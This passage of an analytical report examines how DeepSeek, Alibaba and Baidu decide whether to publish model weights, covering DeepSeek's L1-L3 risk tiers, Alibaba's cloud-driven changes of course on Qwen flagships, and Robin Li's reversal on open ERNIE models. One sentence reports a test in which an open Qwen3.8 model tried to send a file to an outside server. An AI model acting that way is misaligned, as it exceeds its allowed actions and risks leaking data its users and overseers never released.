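A model is L3 if it matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may publish an L3 model's weights only if the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. The committee must approve these releases too, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

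Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning more dangerous ability. The scores are only there to make the comparison easier to follow, since the real policy relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits.

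| Risk area | Strongest open model | Frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 70 | 85 | 85 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 60 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 65 | 75 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 55 | 78 | 63 | L2 |

On average the new model scores 64.5, just above the open models' 62.5 and well below the frontier's 79.5. If DeepSeek went by the average, the model would be L2. But the company cannot publish the weights for three areas and withhold them for the fourth, so the cyberattack score determines the model's level. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website with separate approval, but it could not publish the weights without a documented safety margin for cyberattacks.

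If the margin were too small, DeepSeek might train a version that scores only 72 for cyberattacks. That version would be L2, and the committee could approve it without the L3 margin. People would then download a weaker model than the one DeepSeek was selling, even if both had the same name. Guancha notes that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It is hard to make such reductions last once people can retrain the model.

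DeepSeek could also wait. Suppose it shelves the original model, and eight months later the best closed models score 93 for cyberattacks. The shelved model still scores 85, so it drops to L2. If another company then publishes weights that score 88, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area, though it would be as useful to an attacker as before.

A sensible argument for this is that an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so DeepSeek's release would add little danger. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must include how much danger the release adds, how likely and severe the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what the release contributes cumulatively.

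But it also means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else. If one company publishes a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1, where the rules do not require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek would then rely on its ordinary safety assessment to catch the problem. The record of cumulative contribution might help by showing that many small additions had become a large one.

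As the press describes them, the tiers also overlap if the strongest open model overtakes the closed ones. A DeepSeek model could then be both L1, because it is weaker than the best open model, and L3, because it matches the best closed one. This could happen in a single area, as Kimi K3's coding result in July suggests.

L2 could become routine for DeepSeek. If its current model is the strongest open one in some area, a successor that is at least as capable there will be L2 or higher. Most new flagships would then need the committee's approval, including many that pose no unusual danger.

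### What the policy binds DeepSeek to do

Guancha quotes the commitment to open weights as 本公司坚持开源权重路线, or "the company adheres to the open-weight route". This comes from the company itself, so it is more reliable than anything in the leaked transcript, but it does not specify a model, date or licence. The rules that follow prohibit DeepSeek from publishing weights in some cases but never require it to publish them. DeepSeek can keep even an L1 model closed for any reason, although it may publish one after the ordinary assessment.

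Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest model may also be open, and the policy now sets conditions on whether it will be. The L3 rule applies only once DeepSeek catches up with the frontier in at least one of the four areas.

That is also when DeepSeek would have the strongest commercial reason to withhold the weights, since it could charge more for access if nobody else could run the model. Liu doubts that companies will keep to their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests. At L3, however, safety and profit would often both favor withholding the weights. If DeepSeek withheld its first frontier model and cited safety, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had acted mainly for safety or for profit.

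Outsiders would have little to check. DeepSeek decides which models to compare its own against, how to read the tests and how much margin is enough. ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. It will publish a model card, a short public description, with each model whose weights it releases. According to Cheng, the card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the evaluation, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release. None of the accounts mentions a similar duty to explain why it has withheld a model's weights.

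The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, which should make it harder to adjust a test result to suit a launch date. But the committee itself includes both safety and product staff, and its members work for a company that Liang controls. It would probably stop a careless release, but it is less likely to block a release he really wanted or insist on one he opposed.

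The committee also reviews major changes to the policy, so DeepSeek can change the rules without anyone else's consent. The licence could change too. Cheng reports that licence agreements and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover the harms the policy identifies. The MIT licence contains no such restrictions, so DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or choose another licence to bind people who download its models. ChinaTechNews expects it to keep MIT. Under stricter terms, a model's weights would still be open, but some current users might not be allowed to use them.

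### Why written rules could help openness last

The policy could also make DeepSeek more likely to publish a frontier model. Without it, anyone at the company nervous about a release could argue that the model was too dangerous, and nobody would have an agreed way to answer. Under the policy, they have to discuss particular harms and how far the model is from causing them. L3 is a demanding condition, but it is less restrictive than a ban, which DeepSeek could have chosen.

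A written procedure would also help DeepSeek defend its releases. If someone misused a DeepSeek model and Beijing considered stopping open releases, the company could show officials its tests, the committee's decision and the recorded margin. That might not save open releases after a disaster, but it would be a better defence than Liang's remarks about culture and restraint. Investors preparing for a stock-market listing would probably want such a record too.

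Other developers were becoming more cautious at the same time. Liu reports that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January. If DeepSeek had published a frontier model in those weeks with no safety procedure, critics could easily have attacked it. According to Zhao, DeepSeek says the policy is meant to manage the risks of releasing weights while preserving the value of openness, and that it does not regard openness itself as a risk.

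This is a good argument for models below the frontier, where the conditions are clear enough to meet and DeepSeek has little to gain from withholding. It is weaker at L3, because the policy makes both releasing and withholding the weights easier to defend. How DeepSeek handles its first L3 model would be better evidence than the policy's text. If the company published the weights with a detailed account of the margin, the procedure would have worked as its defenders hope. But DeepSeek could also sell access to the model for a year, say only that the margin was insufficient, and still comply with every rule in the policy.

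## Alibaba: open releases explained by cloud sales, and four changes of course

Alibaba's leaders say they publish models because people who use a free Qwen model need computing power, which Alibaba sells. This is a more ordinary business reason than Liang's. Even so, the company changed course four times in fourteen months. It stopped releasing its flagship openly in September 2025, closed more of its range in the spring of 2026, released a new flagship openly that August and kept the next one closed in November.

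### What the executives said in 2025

Joe Tsai, the chairman, talked mostly about how open models would help other people. At the World Government Summit in February 2025, and in an op-ed published at the same time, he presented them as a way to democratise AI, according to Thailand4's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI Development* (2025). A month later he told a CNBC forum in Singapore that new applications would come from open models, because small businesses and individuals could adapt them freely. Alibaba (2025) wrote in its summary of the event that he had "reaffirmed" its commitment to open source, but the summary contains no promise about any particular model.

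Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, explained the policy at more length to the Chinese outlet LatePost in April 2025. Pandaily's translation, *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, describes him as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. Zhou said the company decided to open Qwen in August 2023 because it expected models to become a basic input to production and thought opening them would spread them faster. He said it also expected open models to improve faster, because talented outsiders would work on them and companies would readily try a free model and report what they found.

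LatePost then asked Zhou about a saying of Harry Shum, his former colleague at Microsoft, that the company in first place is always closed and the one in second place opens its technology. Zhou answered that Spark and Flink, two open programs for processing large amounts of data, had become the industry standard. That is a fair reply to the idea that only companies that are behind release their technology, but he didn't say what Alibaba would do if it were in first place.

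Zhou also argued that staying closed was the riskier choice, since open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. Even if this forecast for the whole industry is right, a company with a lead could still keep its model closed and charge for it until open models catch up.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive, came closest to a promise. Commenting on results for the March quarter of 2025, he said Alibaba was "remaining firmly committed to open source", according to Alizila's *AliViews*. That September he told the Apsara Conference, the company's annual technology event, "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen", according to Alibaba Cloud. Wu had the authority to keep such a promise, but Qwen is a family of models, from ones that run on a phone to ones that need a rack of servers, and he didn't say which he meant.

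Lin Junyang, the technical lead, was known as one of the strongest supporters of openness inside the company. The Financial Times article *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* associates him with free models that run efficiently and at low cost on users' own devices. Those models were popular with developers, but people who run a model on their own laptops don't rent a server from Alibaba.

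### From a free download to a cloud bill

Tsai described the link between open releases and revenue most clearly in February 2026, at the World Government Summit in Dubai. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he divides open developers into companies that only make models, which struggle to earn money from them directly, and "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own the cloud and the applications. He says Alibaba makes money because people are "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". Inference means running a trained model to get answers.

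An insurer that wants to sort its claims automatically might start by downloading a Qwen model and testing it on a few hundred documents. It pays Alibaba nothing at this stage. If the test goes well, the insurer rents chips for a week to train the model further on its own past claims. It then needs chips all day to run the finished system, along with storage, a database and a network connection, and it pays for these through a monthly cloud bill.

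This argument is weak because it assumes the insurer's bill will come from Alibaba, when the insurer could run the same weights on its own servers or on a competitor's cloud. ARPU's *Why Alibaba Is Giving Away Its Advanced AI Models for Free* compares the strategy to giving away razors in order to sell blades. That works best when only one company's blades fit the razor, but Qwen runs on anyone's chips.

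Zhou answered that customers want a strong model, low cost and computing capacity that grows and shrinks with their needs, and that Alibaba can tune its models and its cloud together. This gives Alibaba an advantage with Qwen, though others can use it too.

Wu told investors in March 2026 that Alibaba's share of the cloud market, presumably the Chinese one, had risen to 36%, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*. As a rough estimate, if Alibaba gets 36% of what an open model's users spend on computing, they would have to spend about 2.8 times a closed model's revenue for Alibaba to earn the same amount. A small model that thousands of companies adopt could easily reach that level, but a flagship might not, because many of the customers who need the best model would pay for it even if it were closed. The multiple would be far higher abroad, where Alibaba's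 market share is much smaller; a 10% share, for example, would make it ten.

Alibaba can also earn money from other companies' open models. Zhou said that Alibaba Cloud had supported DeepSeek's models from the beginning because a cloud company should offer customers a choice. By August 2026, it was selling access to Kimi K3 running on Alibaba's own chips. Cloud sales therefore give Alibaba a reason to want many good open models to exist, but a weaker reason to pay for making them itself.

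### Which models Alibaba opened

| Date | Strongest new model | Its weights | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | Smaller Qwen2.5 models open |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open | Seven smaller Qwen3 models open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | April's models still available |
| March to May 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, then Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B open |
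| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open | Qwen3.8-27B open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Smaller versions promised |

*Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba had always sold the Max series as a closed flagship until August 2026. The November launch of Qwen4-Max without open weights was therefore a return to its usual practice with Max models after a single exception. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", which can give the impression that Alibaba had broken with a tradition of opening them.

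The April 2025 release is harder to classify. Alibaba presented the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as its flagship. It was a large model for its time, since parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) reported that the company also said all its Qwen3 models were open source. That was true then, but five months later Alibaba added a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to the series and did not release its weights.

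Other statements from that year went out of date in the same way. In July, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said Qwen had openly released models of every size and for every type of data (China Daily, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025). At the August earnings call, management said Alibaba's open models let customers develop their own AI applications (AllMind, *BABA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). By the November call, management was presenting the closed Qwen Max as the flagship (AllMind, *Q2 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*). In its announcement of the same results, Alibaba still called its leadership in open-source AI "undisputed" and cited more than 180,000 models that others had built from Qwen.

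Both descriptions were accurate because they referred to different products. Alibaba was leading in open models with one set and selling the other. The executives called both sets Qwen, so a listener could easily have missed the difference.

### Licences and the revenue-sharing plan

Before adopting Apache 2.0 for its April 2025 models, Alibaba released the largest open Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, under a licence that required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That condition affected only the few firms big enough to compete with Alibaba.

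In August 2026 Alibaba reportedly planned something similar for Qwen3.8-Max, with large commercial users sharing revenue with Alibaba. In his prepared remarks to investors that month, Wu said the company had opened the weights but did not mention such a plan. If Alibaba does collect a share, that would fix the main weakness in Tsai's argument, because Alibaba would earn something even when the insurer runs the model on a competitor's cloud. The weights would still be available to download, but on much less generous terms than Apache 2.0.

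### Lin's departure and the closed models of spring 2026

Lin resigned publicly on X in early March 2026. NetEase's *林俊旸离职140天，Qwen3.8重回开源，阿里大模型还能打吗？* (2026) attributes his departure to a reorganisation. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter and a staff memo, reports that several senior figures left after disagreements over strategy and that Zhou took control.

The change was clear on the 19 March results call, when Wu announced a goal of more than $100 billion a year in external cloud and AI revenue within five years. He also introduced Alibaba Token Hub, a new group that combines model development with the products that use the models. He expected "model as a service", or MaaS, to become the cloud division's largest product. With MaaS, customers pay for each token a model processes on Alibaba's machines. Alibaba quotes him calling it "a new engine" of cloud growth.

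Kevin Xu (2026), in *"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"*, searched that day's results for mentions of open source. He found none in the plans for the future and only one in the chief financial officer's remarks, a reference to Qwen's billion downloads. Xu thought this sounded like an obituary and concluded that Qwen as people knew it was dead. He was right about the next few months, but in August Alibaba openly released what was then its most powerful Qwen model.

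Xu also considered a rumour that the government had told Alibaba to close its models. He rejected it because, the day after Lin resigned, Premier Li Qiang promised support for open-source AI communities in his annual report to the legislature. The government could still have pressured Alibaba privately, but the other Chinese companies kept publishing models that spring, which would be odd if officials wanted them to stop.

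Between 30 March and 2 April, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni, Wan2.7-Image and Qwen3.6-Plus, all closed and available only through its cloud. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, which followed, were also closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that two less capable Qwen3.6 models remained free to download, while Alibaba began charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. The article ranked Qwen3.7-Max as the most capable Chinese model at the time.

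### What an unnamed source said about openness

The statements about cloud revenue so far in this section all came from named executives. The Financial Times quoted an unnamed person familiar with Alibaba's strategy, who said Lin's team had concentrated too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

That contradicts what Tsai had said in Dubai two months earlier. Alibaba declined to comment, and there are reasons to be careful with the remark. The source praised Zhou as capable and in control, so they seem close to the managers who won the argument and would have a motive to make the losing side look impractical. The "which" might refer to benchmark rankings as much as to open source. The source also said Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas, which would make little sense if they were worth nothing to the company.

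Other people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some inside Alibaba were concerned that openness had no clear path to revenue. They also said senior managers had pressed Lin about the resources going into open models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. This account is easier to believe, because executives could think that open models brought in some cloud customers but doubt that they brought in enough to justify the cost.

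Zhou said in his 2025 interview that staying closed was riskier, and a year later he ran the division as it kept its best models closed. But he had been explaining why Alibaba opened Qwen in the first place, and he never said that it would open every flagship.

### Qwen3.8-Max: a promise with a date

On 19 July 2026, two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba said the unfinished model would improve daily. During the preview, customers paid a tenth of the normal price in the daytime and as little as a fiftieth at night.

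The finished version came out on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba said it would publish the weights the following week, along with a 27-billion-parameter model. Alibaba did so. This commitment was far better than any of the general ones from 2025 because it named the models and gave a date, so anyone could check whether Alibaba had kept it, but it covered only those two models.

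Wu repeated the cloud argument on the August earnings call. According to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, he said through an interpreter that a thriving open ecosystem increases demand for Alibaba's cloud, "creating a virtuous cycle". He stated this as a belief and gave no figure for cloud revenue from people who had downloaded Qwen.

Very large open models arguably suit a cloud company best. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes, so its weights alone fill thirty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 27-billion-parameter model fits on one such chip. Few companies own the machines to run the larger model properly, so most people who want to use it have to rent computing power. Wu told investors that Alibaba's newest servers, built around its own chips, could run models of this size efficiently.

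### Qwen4-Max and the silence in November

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November but did not release its weights. It said it would make smaller versions available soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). "Available" could mean open for download or only for sale, though Alibaba's past practice suggests that at least some will be open.

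Three days later, Wu told investors in prepared remarks that Qwen4-Max was among the world's leading models for coding and agent work, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). The remarks don't mention open weights or give a reason for closing the model, although Wu had told investors in August why opening the previous flagship was good for the cloud business.

Wu may have come closer to an explanation when he discussed on the call whether models or applications would matter more. He doubted that an application could keep its users for long without a distinctive and stronger model behind it. According to National Business Daily, he said customers can easily switch between applications when many use the same model. His reasoning favours keeping the weights of the best models private, though he was not talking about weights. Alibaba sells its own applications,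 including the Qwen app and QwenWork, an assistant for office workers. If its flagship model were open, any competitor could build a similar product on it.

In 2025 Tsai had welcomed that same result, with small companies everywhere building applications on free models. It helps Alibaba's business of renting out computers, but Alibaba now also wants its own application to win, and there it hurts. The two men's arguments can therefore each be right about a different part of the business.

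Safety might also have played a part. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and added training to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. She also mentions a finding by the AI company Cohere that an open Qwen3.8 model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But she describes the safety work as a feature of Qwen4-Max, and does not report Alibaba saying that the weights were too dangerous to release.

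### How well cloud sales explain the record

If a company publishes models to sell cloud services, it should open the ones that bring in customers and close the ones that customers will pay for directly. Alibaba's smaller models fit this well. It kept releasing them even in the spring of 2026, when its leaders had almost stopped talking about open source. Zhou told LatePost that the 4-billion-parameter model was for phones, the 8-billion model for personal computers and cars, and the 32-billion model for companies. Nobody would pay much for online access to the smallest of these, so Alibaba gives up little revenue by publishing them and gets a large audience of developers.

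Qwen downloads grew quickly while Alibaba's flagship was closed. Alibaba counted more than a billion in February 2026 and more than three billion in August, about a week after it opened Qwen3.8-Max, so almost all of the growth must have come from other models. A Hugging Face report quoted in Fortune (2026) called Qwen "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem". Because Alibaba didn't need an open flagship to have a large community, its decision to open one in August is harder to explain by a general need for developers.

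The closed Max models also fit the cloud-sales explanation. In the spring, the Financial Times reported that most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue still came from leasing chips. An open model helps that business because customers need something to run on the chips they rent. But it can hurt MaaS sales, since anyone with the weights can set up the same service and charge less. As Wu moved the company towards MaaS, the goal of selling cloud services gave him a stronger reason to keep the flagship closed.

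By August the model and application services that Wu was counting on had annualised revenue of more than 16 billion yuan, and management wanted 30 billion by the end of the year. Launching a closed flagship six weeks before that deadline would probably help Alibaba reach the target. That gave the company a motive to keep the model closed, but it doesn't prove that the target was the reason.

A shortage of computing power pushed in the same direction. Wu told investors in August and November that demand would continue to exceed supply. An open model is meant to create more demand, but a cloud company that has already sold most of its capacity can't serve many more customers, so it would rather sell what it has at a better margin. Cloud sales should therefore give Alibaba the most reason to release models openly when it has idle chips.

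Cloud sales do not easily explain what Alibaba did in August. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both reportedly have 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba released them about three months apart, with the same cloud division, chief executive and shortage of chips. Yet it opened only one of them. One can argue that either choice helps cloud sales, so nobody could have predicted from that motive alone which model Alibaba would open.

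Alibaba's prices don't show whether it closed models to make money from them, either. Its overseas price per million output tokens was $7.50 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, $6 for the open Qwen3.8-Max and $4.50 for the closed Qwen4-Max. A company that closes a model to make money from it might be expected to charge more, but these models may have become cheaper to run, and competition limits what Alibaba can charge whether or not its weights are open. Closing Qwen4-Max does mean that every customer who wants it has to pay Alibaba.

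Cloud growth is no better as a test. External cloud revenue grew 29% in the September quarter of 2025, 35% in the December quarter, 45% in the June quarter of 2026 and 64% in the September quarter of 2026. Growth sped up while the flagship was closed, and again in the quarter when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) puts AI-related revenue in that last quarter at 17.92 billion yuan. Demand for computing is so strong everywhere that nobody could isolate the effect of one open model.

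Alibaba's own chips should make it easier to release future models openly. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that the next Qwen model is training on them, and that Wu expects designing the chips and models together to lower costs. If Alibaba could run Qwen more cheaply than anyone else, it could publish the weights and still win most of the customers, much as Liang expects DeepSeek to. But Alibaba was already talking about this cost advantage by November, and it closed Qwen4-Max anyway.

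### Whether Moonshot forced the August release

Competition from Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a simpler explanation for the exception. K3 drew enormous attention, and two days later Alibaba rushed out an unfinished model at a 90% discount. 网易 reported within the week that Qwen3.8-Max would be open. Alibaba couldn't have trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in two days, but it could have decided very late to publish it.

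NetEase (网易) suggests a related motive, that a company whose technology still trails the closed leaders can best protect its reputation and following by opening its model. One game developer who tried the Qwen preview ranked it below both K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. The finished version did better, trailing only Anthropic's Claude models on a leaderboard Zhang cites. If that ranking was fair, Alibaba released a model very close to the frontier, so weakness alone can't explain why it released the model openly.

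Lv more broadly credits companies such as DeepSeek, which had shown that cheap open models could win market share. This seems right as background, but DeepSeek had shown it long before July, and Alibaba had still kept its Max models closed. K3 is the obvious candidate for what changed that month.

Alibaba's open release of its large Qwen3 model in April 2025 looks a little similar, since it came three months after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention. When LatePost asked Zhou about reports that more than 20% of Qwen's developers had switched to DeepSeek, he said Alibaba had seen no significant migration. But Alibaba had been publishing large Qwen models since 2023, so it might well have released this one openly without pressure from R1.

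Competition and cloud sales can both explain Alibaba's open releases. Some developers become cloud customers, so Alibaba would worry more about losing them when another company offered a better free model. On this account, Alibaba normally keeps its best model closed and opens one when a competitor's open release threatens to draw developers away. This explains what Alibaba did in August better than cloud sales alone, but the evidence is mainly the timing of one release.

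This explanation fits November less well. Moonshot was still competing, and Alibaba's own results for Qwen4-Max were mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, Stan cites scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, although Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on another coding test. If strong competition from Moonshot were enough to make Alibaba open its flagship, it should have been enough then. Perhaps the August release had already won back the attention Alibaba wanted, or perhaps it had brought in too little revenue for managers to repeat it.

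Four days after the Qwen4-Max launch, TechNode reported that Tencent had published the weights of its new model, Hy4. Tencent also has a large cloud business, so its release puts more direct pressure on Alibaba than a start-up could. If Alibaba publishes Qwen4-Max's weights within a few months, competition will look like the better explanation of its policy on flagship models. If it publishes only the smaller versions, what it did in August 2026 will look more like an isolated response to K3.

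## Baidu: Robin Li's change from defending closed models to releasing ERNIE

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, publicly changed his mind about open models, whereas Alibaba's executives kept praising openness while their company's practice changed. Li spent 2024 arguing that open models were a poor choice for almost any business, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next flagship model.

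Li made most of his case in three speeches: to Baidu's staff on 11 April 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, and to staff again that September. The wording of the two internal speeches is less certain because it comes from Chinese outlets that obtained them, but the arguments match what he said publicly in Shanghai.

### The case for closed models in 2024

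In April 2024, Li told staff that the best models in both China and the United States were closed, and that open ones tended to be small and were unproven on a large scale (Liu Jia, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*, 2024). That was a fair description at the time. In Shanghai he made a broader claim, that an open model is weaker than a closed one with the same number of parameters (Sina Technology (新浪科技), *Li Yanhong*, 2024; the title is Li's Chinese name).

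Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model worse, so the claim could only be true because of which developers were publishing. In 2024 the developers with the most money and experience mostly did not publish their best models. The claim would stop being true if one of them, or a talented newcomer, published a top model.

Li expected closed models to extend their lead. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the cybersecurity company 360, told a forum at Harvard that April that talk of open models being inferior was "nonsense", and Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) says many people took this as a reply to Li. In September, Li was still predicting that the gaps between models would widen. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) reports that he told staff that models remained far from their ceiling and that only companies willing to invest for years would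 keep improving. He dismissed benchmark scores that suggested otherwise, because developers can guess what a test contains and train for it.

He also argued that open models cost more to run. In Shanghai he said that if an open model has to be larger to match a closed one, each answer takes more computation and arrives more slowly (Liu Jia's *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (2024)). In September he said that ERNIE's chips were busy more than 90% of the time because many customers shared them, whereas a company that runs its own copy of an open model pays for its chips even when nobody is using them.

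Suppose a server costs 900 yuan a day and can process 100 million tokens a day. At 90% use, it processes 90 million tokens at 10 yuan per million. If one company's staff use it only 10% of the time, it processes 10 million tokens at 90 yuan per million. The company saves the price of the model but pays nine times as much per token for computing.

The arithmetic is right, but Li compared a shared closed model with a private copy of an open one. A cloud company can host an open model for thousands of customers and use its chips just as fully. Baidu was already doing this. Caixin describes one of its development platforms as offering open models alongside closed ones.

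Some customers also have good reasons to accept idle chips. Caixin reported that Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, found closed models too expensive and risky for his work. He ran Alibaba's open Qwen-72B instead and found it as accurate as the closed ones. Li's calculation leaves out what a customer would pay to keep sensitive data on its own machines.

Li's case was stronger when he compared models with ordinary open software. Thousands of programmers can read the code of Linux, a free operating system, fix a fault and send the correction back, so everyone's copy improves. Li pointed out that nobody can do this with a model's parameters. Outsiders don't know which data produced them, and TechNode's *Open source models make little sense says Baidu CEO* (2024) quotes his complaint that it is hard to tell "why the parameters are the way they are". He said Meta invited contributions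 to its open Llama models but still did nearly all the development.

He added in Shanghai that when a company modifies an open model, it ends up with a separate model that misses later improvements to the original. This is mostly true, because the company would have to repeat its training on the new version. Li's argument shows that an open model doesn't improve by itself after its release, but outsiders still help its developer. They write the software that runs open models and publish methods that the developer can copy.

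Finally, Li said that revenue from a closed model funds the next one. TechNode quotes him as saying, "Being closed source allows us to make money", and he considered making money the only way to attract computing power and talent. DeepSeek was already an exception, because its founder's hedge fund paid for its research, but few companies have that kind of funding.

Li acknowledged that open models were useful for teaching and academic research, but he could be scathing about their use in business. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* reports that in July 2024 he called them an "intellectual tax", probably a translation of 智商税, slang for money that people waste because they don't know better.

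Several of these claims were factual and could be tested. Li said that open models were weaker at a given size, that they cost more to run, and that outsiders couldn't improve them the way they improve Linux. The first two depended heavily on which models were available at the time. His claim that the gap would widen was a forecast. His claim that Baidu could fund its research only by keeping ERNIE closed was partly about strategy, since it depended on what else Baidu could sell. Li never promised in these speeches that ERNIE would stay closed. Baidu was selling access to ERNIE, so he also had a product to defend.

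### From Dubai to the release

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February, Li now said that if a company opens up its technology, many people "will be curious enough to try it", which helps it spread much faster. The quotation is from a Reuters story carried by RTHK, *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025). The organisers' summary, *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (World Governments Summit, 2025), reports that he also credited open models with encouraging broader innovation.

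According to EqualOcean's *Robin Li Discusses Innovation at World Government Summit in Dubai* (2025), Li said closed models still had commercial value. The article describes DeepSeek's history carelessly, so it is weak evidence for his exact words, but the remark fits what Baidu did later.

On 13 February Baidu said its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free in April. The next day it announced on WeChat that it would launch the ERNIE 4.5 series over the coming months and make it open source from 30 June. Robin Li explained the decision to open the models on the earnings call of 18 February (Li Dan, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*). He said that "one thing we learned from DeepSeek" was that opening the best models can greatly help adoption. He also said the decision reflected confidence in Baidu's technology, and that he expected ERNIE 4.5 to be the company's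 best model yet.

Baidu began selling ERNIE 4.5 as its flagship in March, along with X1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June, as promised, in ten versions under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to The Decoder, the smallest had 0.3 billion parameters and the largest 424 billion. In a comparison of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a version with 300 billion parameters beat DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion, on 22 of 28 benchmarks.

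Baidu left X1 out, though, and published no comparison with R1 or the leading American models. It had also launched faster "Turbo" versions of ERNIE 4.5 and X1 in April, so by the end of June the open models were no longer its newest. Baidu had sold access to ERNIE 4.5 for more than three months before anyone could download it. On this schedule, a company keeps some of the income from a new model and still gets publicity for opening it.

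### What he answered and what he dropped

In 2024, Li argued mainly that customers who chose an open model would get a weaker model and a larger bill. In 2025, he said that releasing a model openly would bring its developer more users. These arguments mostly concern different things, so someone could believe both that a closed model is the better product and that giving a model away is the best way to get people to try it.

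Li came closest to answering his old argument about quality. He accepted that a strong developer could publish strong work when he opened what he called Baidu's best model and cited its technical leadership as a reason. ERNIE 4.5 was also a counterexample to his claim about size, since publishing it changed neither its parameter count nor its capability.

Li reversed his position on cost without explaining why. In 2024 he said open models were the more expensive option for businesses. By the release of ERNIE 4.5, The Decoder reports, he aimed to let developers build applications without high costs or dependence on one supplier. He may have decided that cloud companies would host open models efficiently, but none of these reports quotes him saying so.

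He also dropped the idea that open models are mainly for teaching and research. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Baidu had put R1 to commercial use in its search engine, the company's main business.

The most important argument he left unanswered was about money. In Dubai he still insisted that leading models need enormous investment. *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels* (Fan, 2025) quotes him saying that someone might find a way to train a model for $6 million, but only after spending billions to learn which way was right. In 2024 he had said that closed models would earn those billions. If Baidu gave its best model away, the money would have to come from cloud services, advertising or applications, and in his reported remarks he doesn't say which. He also never withdrew his point about Linux, but he didn't need to, because adoption is a good reason to open a model even if nobody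 contributes improvements.

Li does not say in any of the accounts that he had been wrong. When he said "We learned from DeepSeek," he acknowledged that he had missed something, which is more than many executives would do on an earnings call. But he was talking about the benefits of openness, which he had hardly discussed in 2024, and he did not address the objections he had pressed for most of that year.

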